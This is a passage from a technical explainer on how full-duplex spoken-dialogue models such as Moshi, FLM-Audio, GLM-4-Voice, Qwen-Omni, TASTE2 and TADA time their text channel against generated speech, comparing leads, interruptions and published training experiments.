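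FLM-Audio has the same layout with Moshi's codec, Mimi, and in its training data the speech starts two tokens after the text. Suppose the sentence about the Paris train takes twelve tokens, including the full stop, and the voice speaks it in 3.4 seconds, or 43 frames:

| Steps | Text channel | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "The train" | silence |
| 3–12 | "to Paris leaves at nine fifteen from platform four." | first 10 frames |
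| 13–45 | wait tokens | remaining 33 frames |

FLM-Audio also delays the acoustic tokens by one step, as Moshi does, so nine frames are complete when the text ends. These frames contain two or three tokens' worth of speech, which puts the text about nine and a half tokens, or 2.7 seconds, ahead. The voice catches up during the wait, and the next sentence starts again with a short lead. An answer of three such sentences never gets more than about 2.7 seconds ahead, compared with 7.6 seconds for a 35-token answer in Mini-Omni. But this limit depends on the length of the unit, and Yao and colleagues also allow a whole paragraph to run without gaps, in which case the lead can grow much as it does in Mini-Omni.

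The RoboEgo paper compares the head start to the way people think and plan before speaking. Two steps last only 160 milliseconds, which is too short to plan much of a sentence. The comparison fits better later, once the text is further ahead of the voice. When the voice reaches "nine", the model has already written "platform four" and could adjust its intonation to suit the end of the sentence, whereas Moshi would not have written those words yet.

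For the first part of FLM-Audio's training, Yao and colleagues arrange the same pairs of sentences and recordings in two formats:

- In the text-leading format, the recording goes into the model's speaking channel, two tokens after the start of the text. The listening channel is empty. This teaches the model to speak what it has written.
- In the text-trailing format, the recording goes into the listening channel and the text follows it. The speaking channel is empty. This teaches the model to transcribe what it hears.

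The trailing text never transcribes the model's own voice. Moshi's pre-training also mixed both orders, but by shifting the text relative to the same audio. FLM-Audio next goes through a transitional stage that combines both tasks in one dialogue. The model transcribes the user's request, writes an answer and speaks it, and special tokens separate the user's words from the model's in the text channel. In the last stage, Yao and colleagues remove the transcription, leaving only text that leads the model's own speech.

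### The weight of a wait token

The training loss in FLM-Audio's first part gives each wait token a weight of 0.01 and each text token a weight of 1. In the example sentence, the 33 wait tokens add up to 0.33 and the text tokens to 12, so the wait tokens account for less than 3% of the combined weight. With Moshi's PAD weight of 0.5, they would account for 58%.

This low weight is reasonable because most wait tokens are easy to predict. When the text of a sentence is complete but the audio is still mid-sentence, the correct token is always another wait. Moshi's text, however, would fall out of alignment with its audio if the model predicted PAD tokens poorly.

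The exception is the start of the next sentence. If the training data continues to wait with probability p at some step, and w is the weight of a wait token, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

At p = 0.99, a weight of 0.5 gives q = 0.98, close to the true value. A weight of 0.01 gives q = 0.50, so the model would start a new sentence at that step half of the time instead of once in a hundred. Yao and colleagues separate their training sentences by random silence, so the start of each new sentence is uncertain. The low weight should therefore shorten the pauses between sentences. Later training on dialogues may correct this, and a real network may not reach the minimum of its loss. Where waiting is certain in the data, p is 1 and the weight does not affect q.

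### Keeping the place in the text

In Moshi, the latest word in the text channel is normally the word to pronounce now. When the text runs ahead of the audio, the network must match the full text so far against its own earlier audio tokens at every step to determine which word comes next in the speech and how much of the current word it has already spoken. This resembles forced alignment inside the network, but no loss directly measures whether the alignment is correct.

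Yao and colleagues found that a single hidden state per step contained enough information to generate the text, the semantic token and the acoustic tokens. In the example, the state at step 8 must lead to both "fifteen" in the text and a sound near the beginning of the sentence in the audio. FLM-Audio's small audio network reads only that state, not the text, so the large network must keep track of how far the audio has got through the sentence.

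This can fail when a sentence repeats a phrase. Suppose the text is "Take the train to Lyon, then the train to Nice." After the first "the train to", the most recent audio matches two places in the text. If the network continues from the later place, the traveller hears "Take the train to Nice" and misses the change at Lyon. If it returns to the earlier place after the second "the train to", the audio repeats "Lyon" and possibly the rest of the sentence. The text is correct in both cases. Moshi can also drop a word from its audio, but the next text token arrives at its own time and shows the network where to continue.

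*MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, May 2026) describes a small open model, with about 0.1 billion parameters, that shows some of these symptoms. One module writes the text, and a second, with only four layers, produces the speech. Each training example has nine parallel streams, one of text and eight of Mimi tokens. The text starts first, and each Mimi layer starts one step after the layer before it, as in Mini-Omni. Mimi layer q starts q + 1 steps after the answer begins, with q apparently counted from zero, since Gong says that only the first text step has no audio. On that count, the first complete frame is ready after step 9, when the model has already written nine text tokens.

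MiniMind-O's short answers are usually stable, but Gong found omitted words and drifting pronunciation in longer English speech. These errors would be expected if the speech module lost track of its position in the text more easily as the text got longer, but the layout is only one possible cause. The model is also tiny, only 21% of its speech-to-speech data is English, and errors in its audio tokens can build up over a long answer regardless of the layout. Gong's scores for agreement between the text and the speech cannot separate these causes.

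MiniMind-O also shows that the text's lead over the audio depends on vocabulary size. Its vocabulary has 6,400 text tokens, compared with about 152,000 in Mini-Omni. A smaller vocabulary splits words into more tokens, so the model takes more steps to write the same sentence and the text gets ahead of the audio more slowly.

### Endings and interruptions

In these models, the text and the speech end separately. After Mini-Omni's text ends, the inference program on Hugging Face fills the text channel with padding at every later step. The program stops generating when layer 7 produces an end-of-audio token, without checking whether the voice has reached the last written word. If the token comes too early, the listener hears only part of the answer that appears in the log. If it comes too late, the voice can add sounds or words that aren't in the text.

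The program can also cut speech short in two ways. It plays audio in groups of four frames and drops an incomplete last group, so up to three finished frames, or a quarter of a second, can be lost. By default, it also limits the question and answer together to 2,048 positions. A ten-second question takes about 500 positions, which leaves room for about 132 seconds of speech. At playback speed, the text of a 500-token answer would be complete after 43 seconds, but the voice would need 143 seconds, so the limit would cut it off.

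Interruptions leave unheard text in the log even when the model works as intended. Yao and colleagues train FLM-Audio to stop both channels half a second after a user interrupts. If the user interrupts the sentence about the Paris train 1.5 seconds after its text began, the model stops at 2.0 seconds. The text was complete at 0.96 seconds, so stopping the text channel removes only wait tokens. At 2.0 seconds the voice has spoken about six tokens, up to "leaves at", so the log contains a time and platform the traveller has not heard.

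Hu and colleagues create interruptions for SALM-Duplex by keeping 0.64 seconds of the model's speech after the user breaks in and replacing the rest of the turn with silence. They don't describe a matching cut in the text. If a user interrupts the 35-token answer after 4 seconds, the voice stops after speaking about 16 tokens, nearly two seconds after the text was complete. MiniMind-O uses a simpler mechanism, in which the system abandons the current answer and starts a new one when it detects the user speaking.

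Words that the model wrote but the user never heard can affect the next turn if they stay in the model's input. A model that has written "platform four" may answer a follow-up question as if the traveller already knew the platform. Its earlier audio tokens show that the words were never spoken, but the model has to use that evidence. A developer could instead delete the unheard words before the next turn. The text channel does not show where to cut, so the developer would have to transcribe the audio that was played or align it with the text.

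## Text and speech in one sequence or in two modules

Moshi, Mini-Omni and FLM-Audio generate text and audio in parallel, with one text token at every step. Other designs put text and audio tokens in a single sequence or use separate networks for text and speech. The rates of text and audio still differ in these designs, and the designer has to decide how much text to supply before each stretch of speech.

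### A fixed ratio in GLM-4-Voice

GLM-4-Voice, an English and Chinese model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses a codec that produces one token for every 80 milliseconds of speech (Zeng, Du and colleagues, *GLM-4-Voice*, 2024). That is 175 bits a second, compared with 1,100 for Mimi, and a separate decoder turns the tokens into a natural voice. Because each frame has only one token, the language model can treat speech as extra vocabulary and needs neither a Depth Transformer nor staggered layers.

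GLM-4-Voice alternates between writing 13 text tokens and generating 26 speech tokens, a 1:2 ratio that LFM2-Audio also uses. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which builds on GLM-4-Voice, reports the same numbers. Since 26 speech tokens last 2.08 seconds, the schedule supplies 13 / 2.08 = 6.25 text tokens for every second of speech. Zeng and colleagues chose the ratio to keep the text ahead of the speech, because the model would otherwise have to generate speech for words it had not yet written. They chose the block size of 26 speech tokens by trial.

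At 3.5 text tokens a second, the speech in each block covers only about 7 of the block's 13 text tokens. Once the text is complete, the model generates the rest of the speech in one block. An answer of 35 text tokens and ten seconds of speech is generated as 13 text, 26 speech, 13 text, 26 speech, 9 text and 73 speech tokens. The model writes the last word after producing 4.2 seconds of audio, but the audio for that word ends at ten seconds. The text therefore leads by 5.8 seconds, which is not much better than Mini-Omni's 7.6.

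The lead depends heavily on the speaker and the language. The rates below are illustrative:

| Voice | Text tokens per second of speech | Tokens spoken per block | Text lead after one block | After two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Slow speaker | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Language with many tokens per word | 8 | 16.6 | −3.6 | −7.3 |

With the slow speaker, the text runs further ahead of the speech. The case in the last row is worse, because the voice has spoken all 13 text tokens after about 20 speech tokens. The model must still produce six more speech tokens, almost half a second of sound, and can only pause, stretch the last word or guess the next one.

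The tokenizer also matters, as in MiniMind-O. Alibaba's Qwen Team enlarged its text vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 tokens, which made encoding 10 to 60% more efficient in most languages, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). A ratio of text to audio tokens that suited the old tokenizer may therefore be wrong for the new one.

Smaller blocks don't change how fast the text gets ahead of the audio. The synthesizer in the *dots.tts Technical Report* takes in one text token per 160-millisecond audio step, which is also 6.25 a second. OmniFlatten, another dialogue model, uses 2 text tokens for every 10 speech tokens. According to *Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models for Simple Streaming Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024), OmniFlatten's developers chose that ratio only to stop the text from getting too far ahead and didn't analyse the alternatives.

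These leads are measured against the audio that the model has generated, which the listener hears later. On one A100 graphics processor, the model of Chiang and colleagues generates about 80 tokens a second. At that speed, the last text token of the 35-token answer arrives after 1.1 seconds. Playback can start only after 13 text and 10 speech tokens, which take 0.3 seconds, so the listener has heard at most 0.8 seconds of audio when the text is complete. Chiang and colleagues use the spare time for reasoning. During two seconds of playback, the model can generate the next block's 39 tokens and about 120 unspoken reasoning tokens. Special tokens separate this reasoning from the text channel.

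The fixed order guarantees that each block of speech follows its quota of text, but not that the voice says those words or when it says them. Speech can also influence the text, since later text tokens come after earlier speech tokens in the same sequence. To make the speech follow the text, Zeng and colleagues trained the model on two versions of each example. One version counted only errors in the text, and the other supplied the text and counted only errors in the speech. The speech was harder to learn and got 20 passes through the data, compared with 4 for the text. This training should make the text strongly influence the voice, but the speech tokens can still depend on the user's question and on the sounds before them.

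### A writer and a speaker in the Qwen-Omni models

The Qwen-Omni models use separate networks to generate text and speech. The Thinker takes in text, sound, images and video and writes the answer. The Talker turns that answer into speech tokens as the text arrives. In the first version, described in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker receives both the Thinker's text and its hidden states.

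The Thinker could generate the same text with the Talker switched off, so within an answer the text can influence the speech but not the reverse. This doesn't show how much of that influence passes through the written words, because the Talker might take the next word from the hidden states instead, as Moshi's Depth Transformer might.

Qwen3-Omni mostly closes that second route. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), its Talker no longer receives the Thinker's internal representations of the text, only its audio and image features. This lets a search tool or safety filter change the text before the Talker speaks it. If a timetable program corrects "nine fifty" to "nine fifteen", the Talker receives the corrected words without the hidden state that led the Thinker to write "fifty". The wrong time can still leak through if the traveller asked "Is it nine fifty?", because the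 Talker can use both the audio features and the conversation history. Even so, this design gives a much better reason to expect edits to carry over into speech than anything in Moshi or GLM-4-Voice.

It is less certain whether the route has stayed closed in Qwen3.5-Omni. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists the Talker's inputs as earlier text, multimodal representations and the streamed text of the current turn. In the caption of its architecture diagram, however, the Talker receives "high-level representations directly from Thinker", which may refer only to the audio and image features.

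Splitting text and speech into two modules does not align them in time. According to the theoretical figures in the Qwen3.5-Omni report, the larger model produces its first text token after 162 milliseconds and another every 17.4 milliseconds, while the first audio is ready after 435 milliseconds. The text of a 35-token answer would be complete after about 750 milliseconds, when the listener would have heard about a third of a second of audio. The Thinker's log contains the text of the whole answer but does not show how much of it has been spoken.

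Chiang and colleagues note that the speech module's output may differ slightly from the text it is given, and cite earlier work that found careful tuning necessary to make the two match. The two-module design is still spreading. *XBot-Omni* (November 2026), a robot model, follows Qwen3.5-Omni's speech architecture and also passes the Talker's hidden states to the module that controls movement.

### ARIA's one-sided limit

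The Talker still has to combine fast text with slow speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, it did so on two parallel tracks, a layout inspired by Mini-Omni. The Qwen Team blames the mismatched rates for skipped words, mispronunciations and ambiguously read numbers in the resulting speech. Qwen3.5-Omni, released in April 2026, puts the Talker's text and speech into one sequence and arranges them by a rule called Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment (ARIA).

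The rule needs neither forced alignment nor a fixed ratio. Let an item (an utterance with its text) contain T text tokens and A speech tokens in total. If any prefix, meaning any stretch from the beginning, contains t text tokens and a speech tokens, then

a / t ≤ A / T.

An item with 20 text tokens and 80 speech tokens has A / T = 4. One can convert its tokens to seconds using the published speeds of the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni model. Its Talker takes 14.2 milliseconds per step, and generation takes 0.178 times as long as the resulting audio, so each step covers about 80 milliseconds of audio. The item therefore lasts about 6.4 seconds.

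| Order of tokens | Highest ratio in any prefix | Allowed? | Speech left after the last text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 text, 4 speech, repeated 20 times | 4 | yes | 0.3 s |
| 5 text, 10 speech, 15 text, 70 speech | 4 | yes | 5.6 s |
| 20 text, 80 speech | 4 | yes | 6.4 s |
| 1 text, 5 speech, 19 text, 75 speech | 5 | no | – |

The last order breaks the rule because the fifth speech token comes before the second text token. The third order is allowed, even though all the text comes before any speech. ARIA therefore limits how far speech can run ahead of text, but not the reverse. This makes sense for a Talker, since the Thinker generates text quickly and may pass along a long piece at once.

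ARIA also handles the language with many tokens per word better than a fixed ratio does. At 8 text tokens and 12.5 speech tokens per second, A / T is about 1.56, so 13 text tokens allow at most 20 speech tokens. GLM-4-Voice would generate 26 speech tokens, six of which would have no corresponding text.

The rule protects less than it appears to, because it counts tokens but doesn't match them to words. Suppose the model speaks the first ten text tokens of the example quickly, at 2.5 speech tokens each, and the last ten slowly, at 5.5. The total is still 80 speech tokens. After five text tokens the rule allows 20 speech tokens, enough to speak eight text tokens. The voice could then be three text tokens ahead of the text without breaking the rule.

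A is unknown until the answer is finished, so the exact check is possible only on complete examples, such as those used for training. During a live answer, the Talker must use an estimate of the ratio or the pattern it has learned.

ARIA should help with the three faults when they occur because speech has run out of text, but it can't eliminate them. If the tokenizer splits 1984 into digits, as Moshi's does, a ratio of 4 still permits a third of a second of speech before the "9" arrives. When the text is far ahead, the Talker must keep track of its position in the text, which was also a problem for Mini-Omni's layout. Qwen3.5-Omni also differs from Qwen3-Omni in its vocabulary and training data, so better speech from the newer model would not by itself show that ARIA was responsible. The Qwen Team has kept the rule in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a September release that takes about a second to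 start speaking.

*MiniCPM-o 4.5* argues against letting text run far ahead of speech, because the voice then keeps reading out text that the model wrote before the user's latest words or the latest camera image. It divides the conversation into one-second chunks and, in the training data, gives each chunk the text tokens whose sounds start in that second. The speech for the last few tokens moves to the next chunk, because pronunciation can depend on what follows ("the" sounds different before "apple" and "car"). If the voice has fallen behind, the model should write less text in the next chunk.

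This keeps the text only about a second ahead of the speech at ordinary speaking rates, no matter how long the answer is. But the training data needs a start and end time for every text token, a requirement ARIA avoids. As in Moshi, the model learns this timing only from examples.

### A second transcript in DuplexSLA

DuplexSLA (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) is a full-duplex model that can operate tools, such as a car's air conditioning, while it talks. It divides time into chunks of 160 milliseconds. Each chunk contains two vectors for the user's sound, then one text token and four 40-millisecond speech tokens for the model's own voice. The third part of the chunk, the action channel, holds up to ten text tokens, which can be plans, tool calls or labels such as "interrupt".

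At one text token per chunk, the model again produces 6.25 text tokens a second, so the text gets ahead of the voice. In one published trace, the model says in Chinese that it will turn on the air conditioning. The text fills eight chunks, and padding fills three more while the voice finishes, so the text ends about half a second early. Zhang and colleagues warn that text tokens don't mark exact timing. A word may appear in one chunk's text slot while its sound plays in the next chunk.

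The team trains the model to write a second transcript of its own speech in the action channel, with each character in the chunk where the voice says it. Copying the text tokens there with a fixed delay wouldn't help, because the gap between text and voice varies. About 90,000 of the roughly 500,000 hours of audio in the first training stage are for this task. Another 90,000 hours are for training the model to transcribe the user, two chunks (320 milliseconds) late. Zhang and colleagues call the transcript of the model's own speech "delayed" too, so it may trail the voice by a constant amount rather than keep exact time with it.

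This second transcript would be far more useful than the first to someone reading the log, because it could show, to within a chunk or so, which words the listener had heard before an interruption. But it appears to be mainly a training exercise. It has its own instruction, to write down only what the assistant says, and in the published example dialogues the action channel contains plans, labels and tool calls but no transcript.

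The second transcript may not be an independent check on the words, because the network that writes it has the first text token in its input. If the text has "fifteen" and the voice says "fifty", the network could copy "fifteen" and take only the timing from the audio. In training data made by synthesizing speech from text, copying would nearly always give the right answer, so training does little to teach the network to detect spoken mistakes.

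The architecture puts all tokens on a common clock by assigning each one to a numbered chunk, so every tool call has a time. Zhang and colleagues credit the transcription training with keeping that clock consistent. The model calls tools 0.64 seconds after the right moment on average, compared with 2.77 seconds for a speech recognizer followed by a language model. This test measures how promptly the model acts on a request, but it doesn't measure the gap between the second transcript and the voice.

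### One speech unit per text token

The opposite approach drops the fixed audio clock inside the language model. TASTE2 and TADA attach one audio vector to each text token, however long the token takes to say. This removes the rate mismatch within the model's sequence, because text and speech always have the same length and neither can get ahead of the other by more than a fixed number of positions. Playback still requires audio at a constant rate, so the system has to represent timing some other way.

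In TASTE2, Chen and colleagues' model predicts each text token first and its audio vector one position later. The vector summarizes the part of the recording that corresponds to the token. An attention mechanism identifies this part by weighting the audio frames, without setting hard boundaries. The vector contains no explicit duration, but it probably carries some information about speed, since the team could make the model speak faster on request.

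A second network, the detokenizer, converts text-token and vector pairs into ordinary speech units, with 25 units per second of audio. So that the audio can start early, it produces 15 units for every 5 pairs. Those 15 units last 0.6 seconds, but five text tokens usually take about 1.4 seconds to say. For the 35-token answer, seven rounds yield 4.2 seconds of audio, and the remaining 5.8 seconds must be produced after the last pair. These figures nearly match those for GLM-4-Voice. The fixed ratio has moved from the language model to the detokenizer, where it does less harm to the model's reasoning but still makes it unclear which word is being spoken.

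The deployed version of TASTE2 tries to handle interruptions with a component that buffers the audio, releases it when the user's device requests more, and only then adds the corresponding text to the conversation history. This should keep unheard words out of the next turn, but it depends on how the system matches text to audio. If it adds all five tokens that triggered each 0.6-second piece of audio, the history will get ahead of the speech, because 0.6 seconds fits only about two tokens.

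TADA, from the company Hume AI and Dartmouth College, makes the timing explicit. Dang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TADA*, first use forced alignment to assign each text token to one frame of the recording, at 50 frames a second. The language model then predicts three things for every token: a sound vector, the number of empty frames before the token's frame, and the number after it. If p(i) is the frame of token i and f(i) the number of empty frames before it, then

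p(i) = p(i−1) + f(i) + 1.

Suppose "at" is in frame 75 and the model predicts nine empty frames before "nine". Then "nine" is in frame 85, or 1.70 seconds into the recording. A decoder places each vector at its frame and fills in the sound between them.

TADA's output includes a time for every text token, in 20-millisecond steps, which none of the other designs here provide. That time marks one point within the token's sound, not its start or end, and reflects any errors the aligner made in the training data. The text also runs a fixed number of positions ahead of the sound vectors so that the model can look ahead a little, but anyone reading the log can correct for this offset by counting tokens.

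Pairing each text token with exactly one slot for its sound lets TADA fit 682 seconds of audio in a context of 2,048 tokens. An interleaved model that uses 3 text tokens and 25 speech tokens a second fits only 73 seconds. The pairing also makes it hard for the speech to diverge from the text. Dang and colleagues tested this by giving several systems text to read aloud and counting the samples with a character error rate above 15%. TADA had none, while three other synthesizers had 17, 24 and 41.

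That is good evidence against skipped and invented passages, but the threshold is too coarse to catch errors in single words. Saying "fifty" for "fifteen" in "The train leaves at nine fifteen" changes 3 of 32 characters, or 9%, and would pass. Giving each token a slot doesn't ensure that the slot holds the right sound, so the network must still learn content agreement. Dang and colleagues point out that a system could check each vector against its token before going on and reject bad ones, but they have used such a check only to keep the speaker's voice consistent.

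TASTE2 and TADA differ most in whether the text directly affects the sound. TASTE2's detokenizer receives the text token together with the vector, so the text can still affect the sound after the language model has finished. TADA's decoder receives only the vectors and their positions. If an experimenter changed "fifteen" to "fifty" in TADA's finished text and left the vectors alone, the decoder would still produce "fifteen". To change the speech, the experimenter would have to edit the text before the language model computes the vector from it.

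## Training experiments that vary the alignment

To compare ways of arranging text and audio, researchers train a model several times, changing only the text channel or its timing. Nearly all of these experiments measure how sensible the resulting speech is, so they provide good evidence of what a model gains from a text channel but much weaker evidence of whether the voice speaks the written words.

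### Moshi with and without its text

For Moshi's 2024 release, Défossez and colleagues trained a series of versions from the text model Helium. Each version was given three seconds of speech to continue. Whisper transcribed the continuations, and a small text model scored the transcripts by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the words are more predictable. The team also counted the characters in the transcripts, because weak speech models tend to fall silent. Each row below changes one setting from the row above it.

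| Version | NLL | Transcript length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| No acoustic delay | 4.36 | 486 |
| Acoustic delay of one frame | 4.12 | 529 |
| Acoustic delay of two frames | 4.09 | 519 |
| Semantic token weighted 100 instead of 1 | 3.75 | 538 |
| Separate Depth Transformer weights for each audio token | 3.65 | 602 |
| Inner monologue added | 2.77 | 1,920 |

The first frame of acoustic delay lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.24, and the second lowers it by only 0.03. Kyutai therefore lost little by fine-tuning Moshi with a one-frame delay, which cuts latency by 80 milliseconds compared with two frames.

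The delay also determines how much the Depth Transformer helps. Défossez and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. When each audio token came one step after the previous one, much as in Mini-Omni, the Depth Transformer lowered the perplexity only from 42.2 to 40.3. When all the acoustic tokens shared a two-frame delay, it lowered the perplexity from 135.4 to 36.8. Staggering the tokens can therefore nearly replace the Depth Transformer, but the first frame then takes 640 milliseconds to complete.

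The inner monologue had a far larger effect than any delay. If the NLL is an average per token, the perplexity of the transcripts fell from 38 to 16, and they became three times as long. Accuracy on spoken questions also nearly tripled or better:

| Question set | Without inner monologue | With inner monologue | Helium, reading the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
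| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

Adding the text raises the number of tokens per step from 16 to 17. On Llama Questions, the text closes about three quarters of the gap between the speech-only version and Helium, but on TriviaQA it closes less than a third. Défossez and colleagues found that Moshi had trouble with TriviaQA's long or oddly phrased questions, which are rare in the conversations it was trained on.

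These results strongly support having a text channel, but they don't show how its timing matters, because every version with text used the same alignment. They may suggest that the timing doesn't need to be exact. If the test versions followed Moshi's published pre-training recipe, the text channel helped even though its text was up to 0.6 seconds early or late in every example.

### Word-level and turn-level text on the same data

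*TurnGuide* compares two text schemes by training GLM-4-Voice with each on Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of phone calls. The first is Moshi's scheme, which places each word at the time it is spoken and fills the gaps with padding. The second is TurnGuide's own, which writes the text in groups of five tokens without padding.

The team calls its scheme turn-level, where a turn is a stretch of speech without a pause of half a second or more. The text still keeps close to the speech within a turn. Speech comes in blocks of five tokens, or 0.4 seconds, and each text group goes in front of the block in which its first word starts:

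block = ⌊ start time × 12.5 / 5 ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A group whose first word starts at 3.1 seconds goes in front of block 7, which starts at 2.8 seconds. At 3.5 text tokens a second, the text is then at most about a second and a half ahead. The experiment therefore compares fine alignment with somewhat coarser alignment, and neither version lets the text run freely as Mini-Omni does.

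To test the models, the team gave them 30 seconds of a call and had them continue it for 90 seconds. GPT-4o rated transcripts of 1,000 continuations for meaning and coherence. Real calls averaged only 3.3 out of 5, so the team rescaled the scores to make 3.3 equal to 10.

| How the two speakers' audio tokens alternate | Text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | none | 4.76 |
| One token at a time | Moshi's word-level scheme | 5.58 |
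| Five tokens at a time | none | 5.91 |
| Five tokens at a time | groups of five tokens | 7.27 |

Grouped text outperforms Moshi's word-level text by 1.69 points, but the two versions also arrange their audio differently. In the rows without text, the audio layout alone accounts for 1.15 points. If the effects are additive, the text scheme accounts for the remaining 0.54 points, about a third of the gap. Compared with the text-free version that has the same audio layout, word-level text gains 0.82 points and grouped text gains 1.36.

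Giving text tokens two or three times the weight of speech tokens in the training loss raised the grouped version's score by another 0.4 to 0.5 points, to 7.70 and 7.79. This weighting therefore matters about as much as the text scheme. The team suspects that padding, which is easy to predict, made the loss of its Moshi-style version misleadingly low. Moshi halves the weight of PAD tokens to counter this problem, but the team's description of its version doesn't mention doing so.

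Another test varied the timing and group size of the text. Its scores differ from the averages above because they come from only one of the three test settings, the one where the model answers a real caller.

| Change to the grouped text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.76 |
| Groups of 2 tokens | 6.52 |
| Groups of 20 tokens | 6.12 |
| Text 4 seconds late | 5.94 |
| No text | 5.85 |
| Text 4 seconds early | 5.61 |

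Text that is four seconds late barely helps, and text that is four seconds early is worse than no text. Early text does harm partly because the model has to write it before it has heard the caller finish. Mini-Omni's long lead is different because it builds up after the user has finished speaking. Four seconds is far more than a speech recognizer's usual timestamp error, so the test cannot show whether an error of 0.2 seconds matters.

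Two-token groups break up the text nearly as finely as Moshi's scheme does, yet they lose only 0.24 points. In the same setting, the Moshi-style version scored 5.33, which is 1.43 points below the five-token groups. Breaking up sentences is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the Moshi-style version's low score.

The team trained each version only once and left the Moshi-style version out of its listening test. Nine judges rated the dialogues' meaning 3.26 out of 5 for grouped text, 2.69 for the original Moshi and 2.24 for the version with five-token audio blocks and no text. GPT-4o's ratings seem usable, since they agreed with human judges on 25 of 30 pairs of dialogues.

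The grouped version responds more slowly than Moshi. Its calculated delay is 0.69 seconds, compared with a theoretical 0.16 for Moshi, and the gap is too large to ignore in a live conversation. The 0.69 seconds consists of 0.01 for turning the user's speech into tokens, 0.30 for the language model and 0.38 for turning the first five speech tokens into sound. More than half of the delay comes from the sound decoder, so the text groups are not the main cause. The existing decoder needs at least ten tokens for good quality, so reaching 0.69 seconds would require retraining it.

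### FLM-Audio's comparisons

Yao and colleagues compared their contiguous monologue with word-level text by training a version of the model on each, with one pass through 5% of the data from FLM-Audio's first training stage (roughly 50,000 hours). The contiguous version had a lower word error rate in speech recognition (18.2% against 22.3%) and higher accuracy (61.6% against 58.3%) on HellaSwag, a written test that asks for the most sensible ending to a passage.

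The HellaSwag result is the most direct evidence that word-level padding makes a model worse at processing text. The recognition result is harder to interpret because the paper's text names an English test set, LibriSpeech, while its table names a Chinese one, Fleurs. In both versions the text trails speech that the model receives as input, so the experiment doesn't involve speech the model generates.

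The loss weight on padding may also have put the word-level version at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues trained both versions "under the same configuration". If that includes FLM-Audio's loss weights, padding had a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.5 in Moshi. At a step where the training data has padding 70% of the time, a weight of 0.01 lowers the best predicted probability of padding to 2%, compared with 54% at Moshi's weight. The contiguous version can tolerate this because most of its padding is certain, but a word-level version would tend to write words too early.

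Yao and colleagues conclude that the contiguous version converges faster, but they report only one measurement per version, at the end of a short run. Both error rates are far above those of the finished model, and the difference between the two versions could shrink with more training.

After the first part of fine-tuning, the full FLM-Audio model has a word error rate of 3.2% on LibriSpeech, compared with 5.7% for Moshi, although FLM-Audio trained on less than 15% as much audio. Many differences between the models could explain this gap. FLM-Audio started from a different text model, Qwen2.5-VL, and learned from human transcripts as well as automatic ones. Moshi's 5.7% comes from a variant that Kyutai built to show that its design could also transcribe speech, without trying to match the best recognizers. On Llama Questions, FLM-Audio scores 56.3%, which falls between the two published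 figures that Yao and colleagues list for Moshi, 43.7% and 62.3%.

FLM-Audio trains with both text that leads the voice and text that trails it, but no experiment isolates the effect of either order. The closest experiment omits the transitional stage, in which the model transcribes the user before answering. Without that stage, the quality of the written answers falls from 6.58 to 4.59 out of 10, as rated by another language model. Learning to transcribe the user evidently helps FLM-Audio understand requests, though some of the drop may come from less training. No experiment removes the trailing format from the first stage or varies how far the text leads the model's own voice.

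### Alignment and delay in F-Actor

*F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, varied both the lead and the alignment. It trained a one-billion-parameter text model to converse, using about 2,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. Some versions had word-level text, with padding after each word. Others had utterance-level text, with all the padding at the end, much like SALM-Duplex. The audio started zero, one or two frames after the text.

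Two copies of each version then talked to each other about a set topic. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well they stayed on topic, and the team measured the perplexity of the audio tokens.

| Audio delay | Topic score, utterance-level | Topic score, word-level | Audio perplexity, utterance-level | Audio perplexity, word-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 frames | 2.12 | 1.74 | 22.85 | 25.47 |
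| 1 frame | 2.24 | 2.12 | 22.85 | 24.71 |
| 2 frames | 2.30 | 2.78 | 22.43 | 23.22 |

The version without text scored 1.50, with a perplexity of 25.23, so every text scheme kept the conversation on topic better than using no text. Utterance-level text was better at short delays, but word-level text had the best topic score at two frames. The ranking of the two schemes by how well text matched speech reversed in the same way.

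The architecture is a likely explanation. F-Actor predicts each step's text and audio tokens together from the same hidden state, so the audio cannot depend on the text token chosen in that step. With word-level text and no delay, the model has to start speaking each word before that word is in its input. A two-frame delay supplies the word in time. Utterance-level text soon runs several words ahead of the audio, so it needs the delay much less. Moshi avoids the problem because its Depth Transformer receives the new text token before it predicts any of that step's audio.

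This could also explain why Hu and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried word-level alignment in SALM-Duplex. Their model also predicts text and audio in parallel, and its speech is normally delayed by one token. At that delay, word-level text brought no improvement in F-Actor either.

F-Actor also followed instructions about short acknowledgements, such as "uh-huh", more closely with word-level text than with utterance-level text. The prompt specified how many each F-Actor should make while the other was speaking. The correlation between the requested and actual numbers was 0.53 to 0.54 with word-level text, 0.31 to 0.40 with utterance-level text and 0.56 with no text. Writing text far ahead of the audio seems to make it harder for the model to fit these acknowledgements into a conversation.

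F-Actor is the cleanest comparison of the two alignments because it keeps the model, data and audio layout the same. But it is small, and it uses synthetic speech, which is unusually easy to align. Züfle and colleagues also discarded about a quarter of their conversations because the speech didn't match its transcript. Word-level text would probably do less well with timestamps from noisy phone calls.

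### Matched models for text, speech and both

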